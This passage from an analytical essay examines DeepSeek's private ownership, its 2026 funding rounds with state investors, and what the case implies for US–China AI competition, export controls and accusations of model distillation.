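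Zhipu has also done well since. When DeepSeek raised money in June 2026, investors valued it at about $59 billion (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*), while the stock market valued Zhipu at $95 billion. That valuation makes it hard to argue that state backing ruined Zhipu, though it does not prove that Zhipu had better models.

Zhipu is not a clear case of the whole-nation system either. A district fund that buys shares in a promising start-up is practising ordinary industrial policy. As far as Tan's account goes, no central body told Zhipu to build a particular model. The comparison therefore tests whether state-backed investors pick successful companies, and provides little evidence of how a centrally directed AI project would have done.

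### Claims of hidden Party ties

Scanlon writes that an investigation by Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, revealed close ties between DeepSeek and the Communist Party. Scanlon's article supports this with the company's high-tech status, which shows that officials approved of it, and Liang's meeting with Premier Li Qiang. Scanlon dates the meeting to early 2024, about a year before it happened, which makes DeepSeek look like a political favourite long before it released R1.

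Neither fact shows that the Party chose DeepSeek's goals, paid for its work or had a say in its decisions. Secret arrangements remain possible, as they are for any large Chinese company. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek had any of the four features that would identify a whole-nation project before R1.

### The first outside investors, June 2026

DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until June 2026, 17 months after R1, when it closed its first funding round of just over 50 billion yuan. Liang led the round with about 20 billion yuan of his own, though Jiang reported that many people had expected the state's main semiconductor fund to lead it. Tencent put in 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and the National AI Industry Investment Fund reportedly 1 billion, or about 2% of the total.

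Unlike the larger investors, the state fund became a direct shareholder in DeepSeek. Tide News's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026) reports that the other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and received no voting rights. Company records in STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026) show that the fund holds about 0.28% of DeepSeek and the partnership 8.52%. If the fund did pay 1 billion yuan, its stake implies that the whole company is worth about 357 billion yuan, which is within the range of 330 to 420 billion that the press reported.

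With 0.28% of the votes, the fund cannot pass or block any decision. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for the most important decisions, such as changing a company's articles. IT Home (IT之家) put Liang's own stake, direct and indirect, just above that threshold, at about 67.4%, even after a second, larger round in the autumn. He also controls the partnerships that hold the other investors' shares, so he can probably cast around 90% of the votes.

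A direct shareholder has a legal right to see the company's accounts and the minutes of its shareholders' meetings. This could be more useful to the state than the vote, because DeepSeek has told its other investors little. The fund may also have special rights by contract. State investors have taken 1% "golden shares" in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba that came with a board seat. A shareholder register would not show a private agreement like this, so the size of the stake alone is not enough to tell how much influence the fund has.

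Beijing can put pressure on a Chinese company without owning shares in it. It cracked down on quantitative trading in 2021 without owning High-Flyer. The fund's stake may matter mostly as a sign of official approval, which could protect DeepSeek or make officials expect more from it. DeepSeek could have done without the fund's money, since Liang had put in 20 times as much.

Liang seems to have offered investors little say over research. One of Jiang's sources said Liang told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek cared only about making its models more intelligent. In July a Chinese outlet published what it called a transcript of a discussion of more than three hours between Liang and investors, and the newsletter Sinocism (2026) released a translation. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. In its introduction, the outlet says the funding round broke Liang's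 old principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", but also describes him as still focused on artificial general intelligence. A founder's statements to investors before they pay are weak evidence of how the company will behave afterwards.

### State investors in the second round

The state's share grew quickly. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, summarised by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (智东西), reported on a second round in October 2026, in which DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion), 27% of it from state investors. DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) notes, but company records from November largely confirm the report.

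Those records, which STAR Market Daily listed in detail, give each investor's share of a new partnership. Tencent's share was 9.5653%, and it reportedly paid 10 billion yuan, so the partnership must have raised about 104.5 billion. This makes it possible to estimate what each state investor paid:

| Investor | Share of the partnership | Estimated payment (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 |
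| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| China Life (linked fund) | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| China International Capital Corporation (two linked investors) | 1.91% | 2.0 |
| SMIC, a chipmaker (linked fund) | 1.60% | 1.7 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | None (apparently bought shares directly) | 1.0 |

The payments add up to 28.7 billion yuan, or 27% of the round. The last row relies on The Information's report that the national fund invested another 1 billion yuan. The records are consistent with that report. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by slightly more than the partnership's contribution, which 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) gives as 3.439 million yuan. The difference is about 0.16% of the company, almost exactly what 1 billion yuan would buy at the reported valuation of 615.5 billion. If the national fund bought those shares, it now holds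 about 0.39%, and the state investors together have an economic interest of around 5%.

Most of that 5% carries no vote. Tide News reports that DeepSeek kept the structure of the first round, in which a company that Liang controls runs the partnership. According to STAR Market Daily, at least one state investor stayed out because of this arrangement. Others asked for better terms but found that the terms were not negotiable. DeepSeek vetted the investors and rejected at least one that several funds had wanted to bring in. DeepSeek was therefore choosing among state investors, whereas the state chooses the companies in a whole-nation consortium.

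DeepSeek could be this selective because investor demand was so high. It first sought 50 billion yuan and raised more than twice that. Zhidongxi's summary attributes the increase to the rising price of Nvidia's best chips and a wish to have reserves in case the AI boom ended. State money will help pay for DeepSeek's next models, but private investors might well have supplied the same amount. China Mobile and China Telecom can also offer cloud services and business customers, which may be harder to replace than their money.

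The government may gain more leverage when DeepSeek goes public, because Liang can refuse an investor's terms but needs approval from China's regulators to list the company. Yicai reports that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities, one of its new state shareholders, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market and plans to apply at the end of 2026.

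## What the case shows about US–China AI competition

People outside China have mostly argued about what DeepSeek means for the United States and its lead in AI. It is open to question whether the company is typical of China or part of a single national plan, as they often assume, and whether the lessons they then draw for American policy are sound.

### Whether DeepSeek was an outlier

Tan called DeepSeek an outlier both to describe its unusual funding and to predict that its success would probably not be repeated. He thought China could claim the ability to build frontier models only if its innovation system could reproduce the conditions behind that success. He considered this unlikely because most Chinese technology companies had rigid hierarchies and close ties to the state or the industry's giants.

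Groenewegen-Lau reached a similar view from investment figures in *DeepSeek's success masks China's weakening innovation model* (2025), written for MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China. He reported that venture capital investment in China fell 32% in 2024 to $33 billion. The United States attracted $178 billion and Europe $51 billion. As recently as 2020, China's venture market had been one and a half times the size of Europe's. He attributed the decline to the retreat of foreign investors and the state's growing say over which technologies companies develop.

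Other Chinese laboratories have since matched or surpassed DeepSeek's models. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, which the company says rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

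The best Chinese models remain some months behind the best American models on the market, and American companies also have stronger unreleased models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put the gap at "several months or more" when he testified to Congress in April (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Several Chinese companies have stayed fairly close to the frontier for nearly two years, even as it has advanced.

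DeepSeek was not an outlier in its results, since Moonshot and Alibaba achieved similar ones without a hedge fund behind them, and Alibaba is one of the giants that Tan thought were holding innovation back. Their success partly depended on DeepSeek's, though, because DeepSeek published its models and methods. Zhipu (now called Z.ai abroad) adopted DeepSeek's technique for reducing the computing needed to process long texts. The Diplomat's *Should Beijing Get Credit for Incubating DeepSeek?* (2025) had suggested that a single outlier might be enough to set off a wave of AI development, and something like this seems to have happened.

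The venture capital figures are a poor guide to the funding of AI laboratories in particular. DeepSeek reached the frontier without venture capital. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, which does not count as venture capital either. DeepSeek alone raised about $23 billion in 2026, equal to about 70% of all venture investment in China two years earlier.

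Groenewegen-Lau was right, however, that the state would fill the gap left by private investors. In *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, Wency Chen (2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. Part of the rise reflects private investors leaving, but the state is also adding money, including a new national venture fund of about $138 billion. Chinese founders now have fewer private backers to choose from, which matters less to someone like Liang, who already owns a hedge fund.

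### Breakthroughs and industrial revolutions

Guo and Xu doubt that strong models will be enough. They argue that a party-state can mobilise resources and produce "shining stars" such as DeepSeek or Sputnik, but that an industrial revolution needs a long series of innovations that build on one another, and customers who can pay for them. High American wages give companies a reason to automate, while Chinese demand is weak. Guo and Xu also put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%.

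DeepSeek is an odd example of what a party-state can mobilise, since the state did not pay for R1. Guo and Xu's claim that no industrial revolution has begun outside "advanced democratic capitalism" is also weak, because it rests on very few cases and hardly anyone in Britain could vote when the first industrial revolution began. Their distinction between a breakthrough and broad economic change is more convincing, as is their point about computing power. Chan reports that the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than 30 times Alibaba's yearly average.

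The evidence on demand for Chinese models is mixed. Guo and Xu compare ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users with the 10 to 150 million monthly users of each leading Chinese model. Their comparison leaves out people who download open-weight models and run them elsewhere. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But downloads bring in little money, and American companies earn far more from their models.

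Beijing is trying to create domestic demand for AI. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for AI to reach 70% of six key areas of the economy and government by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials can meet such targets without making anyone more productive. An earlier rush to build data centres left up to 80% of the new computing capacity unused, according to MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* (2025).

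### The "Sputnik moment" and the single plan

After R1's release and the fall in Nvidia's shares, some commentators declared a "Sputnik moment", as a column for Project Syndicate noted. The Soviet government built Sputnik, and the American government responded with its own programmes, including NASA, so the comparison suggests that DeepSeek was a state project and that Washington should answer it with another. The cases also differ because the Soviet Union kept its rocket designs secret, whereas American laboratories could read DeepSeek's papers and use its methods. People's Daily later rejected the comparison for different reasons.

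The World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* (2025) attributes the success of companies "from DeepSeek to MiniMax" to years of national strategy and cooperation between the state and business. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, describes a much less orderly industry, in which Chinese AI companies cut prices until nobody makes a profit and poach one another's researchers. DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in May 2026. More than 30 provincial governments back their own favourites, and Anhui's government cites competition with other regions as the reason for its investments in its AI plan.

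Beijing encourages some of the rivalry between provinces, so that rivalry does not prove it has lost control. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026) explains that local officials win promotion by delivering visible results in sectors that the central government favours. Provinces that want money from the National AI Industry Investment Fund usually have to contribute their own. Beijing also plans some things directly, such as the network of eight computing hubs that moves work from coastal cities to provinces with cheap power. Even so, it supports several approaches to developing AI and has not settled on one.

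Haiqing Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses the term "managed pluralism" for a system in which the state supplies electricity, data centres, chips and trained people, and companies compete to use them. This describes DeepSeek better than the idea of a single plan does, but it would fit almost any successful Chinese company, as would the broadest definitions of the whole-nation system.

Chinese companies and officials also want different things from AI. Chan argues that China is running several races, and that its policymakers care most about spreading AI through the economy and putting it in physical products such as robots. Unitree alone made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. DeepSeek's stated aim, artificial general intelligence, is closer to that of the American laboratories than to Beijing's main priority. However, some of the difference between the countries may be due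 to China's shortage of chips, which is partly why Chinese laboratories work hard on efficiency. With more chips, they might behave more like their American rivals.

### Why chips differ from models

The picture of a single national plan fits China's chip industry much better than its AI model developers. MERICS finds that the state gives its heaviest support to semiconductors and much less direct support to models. The state's main chip fund has announced three rounds totalling 683 billion yuan since 2014. Huawei coordinates chipmakers and equipment suppliers, and has access to as much as 70% of the advanced capacity at SMIC, the only Chinese company that can make 7-nanometre chips. Chan calls the effort "Manhattan Project-like". The state set the goal and supplied much of the money, as in a whole-nation project, but it is less clear whether it formally put Huawei in charge.

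The difference has practical causes. A chip factory costs billions and depends on machines and materials from many suppliers, so a single missing item can stop production. Foreign governments can also block sales of the machines. Model developers need far fewer suppliers, and they draw much of their work from open-source software and published research, which are hard to embargo. The goal in chips is also clearer, because China is trying to make things that foreign companies already make. Groenewegen-Lau had expected the whole-nation system to work best on such goals.

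The state's effort to build a domestic chip industry has so far worked only in part. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% of the market before 2023. Some of that shift came from export controls, which stopped Nvidia from selling its best products in China. Individual Chinese chips remain well behind Nvidia's, and DeepSeek judged Huawei's Ascend 910C inadequate for training its models. Tsinghua Unigroup, one of the best-known beneficiaries of the state's chip fund, collapsed. These troubles and DeepSeek's success with private money don't show whether a private company could have solved the chip industry's problems or whether the state would have failed at language models.

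### How Beijing's policy has shifted

China's AI policy has also changed several times. In a history published in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and relaxes it when it feels weak. It divides the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | Carnegie's name | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Go-Go Era | Heavy investment and few rules |
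| 2020 to late 2022 | Crackdown Era | Fines and investigations of technology companies, and rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Catch-Up Era | Looser rules, after ChatGPT and an economic slump |
| From early 2025 | Crossroads Era | Rapid adoption of AI, with signs of tighter control |

DeepSeek belongs to the Catch-Up Era. In April 2023 regulators proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of everything their models learned from or produced, which was effectively impossible. After scholars and companies objected, regulators issued milder final rules in July, the month Liang founded DeepSeek. The company therefore shows what a private laboratory could do during a fairly permissive period, and may be a weaker guide to the periods before and after it.

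Carnegie's pattern is a weak basis for prediction because it rests on little more than one full cycle. Its two main causes also had opposing effects in 2025, because Beijing had regained confidence in its technology while the economy remained weak.

### Export controls

R1 led some people to conclude that American export controls had failed, since a Chinese company had nearly caught up in spite of them. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), argued the opposite. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the American models it was compared with, by a factor that he put at about two in training cost. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier:

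4 × 2 = 8

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Amodei's company, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30–50 million, the trend predicted a cost of about an eighth of that, or roughly $4–6 million, and DeepSeek's figure for V3 was $5.6 million. By this estimate, V3 cost about what the trend predicted, and the new development was that a Chinese company got there first.

Amodei argued that the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He said AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips, costing tens of billions of dollars or more, and that smuggling on that scale would be hard to hide. He expected such systems in 2026 or 2027, and thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting the chips to build them.

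Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for stronger controls before R1 came out. His arithmetic also depends on a rough trend and on a cost for which Anthropic has not published an exact figure. But his main point about DeepSeek is sound. The company bought its A100s before the controls existed, and the H800s it used for V3 were legal until October 2023. Carnegie likewise judges that the first controls had only a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied. So DeepSeek's early success is weak evidence for or against stricter controls.

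Later evidence on the effect of the export controls is mixed. Liang had called the chip ban his main obstacle, and Carnegie reports that a shortage of advanced chips may have delayed DeepSeek's next reasoning model. Chan agrees that the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories, but he thinks they also pushed China to develop its own chips much faster, which may help it in the long run. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to make 500,000 of its own. These chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and production plans often slip. If the companies come close to their targets, China will have more than a million new AI chips a year that American export controls on finished chips cannot block.

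Whether the export controls are working depends on their purpose. They have probably helped the United States keep its lead, but they have not stopped Chinese companies from following a few months behind.

### Distillation

Chinese companies may also have kept that gap short by copying American models. OpenAI and Anthropic said early in 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled their models on a large scale, and the US government made a similar accusation in April (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies, including DeepSeek, of extracting billions of tokens from American models through intermediaries that disguised who was asking. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' AI strategy and said the Chinese government probably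 knew about it.

The agencies' evidence on R1 is thin. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1. One, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, although the agencies say DeepSeek did this between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may partly mean those later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, came out early enough that they could have been used to train the original versions.

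OpenAI's o1, the model that R1 matched in reasoning, is not on the list. It would have been hard to copy directly because OpenAI hid most of its reasoning from users. DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers without first giving it worked examples to imitate. The team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark judged R1-Zero more important than R1, according to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

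Chan takes the distillation campaigns seriously and wants the United States to prevent them, but argues that they cannot fully explain China's progress. Distillation can improve a model only so much, and American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. The size of the gap does not show whether Chinese laboratories rely on copying, because a company that copies and one that does its own research could both be several months behind. If copying proved essential, Chinese laboratories would find it hard to overtake the companies they copy.

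China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common, neutral technique, and said American companies had distilled many Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). It promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The American agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to disguised access and broken terms of use, which the commerce ministry's statement did not address. Proof that the Chinese government knew of the practice would not mean that the government had ordered it.

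### What private ownership implies

DeepSeek's private ownership meant that Liang chose its research and High-Flyer bore the risk, but it did not prevent the state from intervening. After R1, when the state held no shares in the company, the authorities in Zhejiang began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff, according to reports cited by Carnegie. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets.

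In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

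Liang chose when to release R1's parameters to the world, a decision that made DeepSeek famous abroad. If the draft takes effect, he may need a licence to do the same with a future model. Such controls would not turn private laboratories into state projects. The United States restricts what Nvidia can sell to China without running the company.
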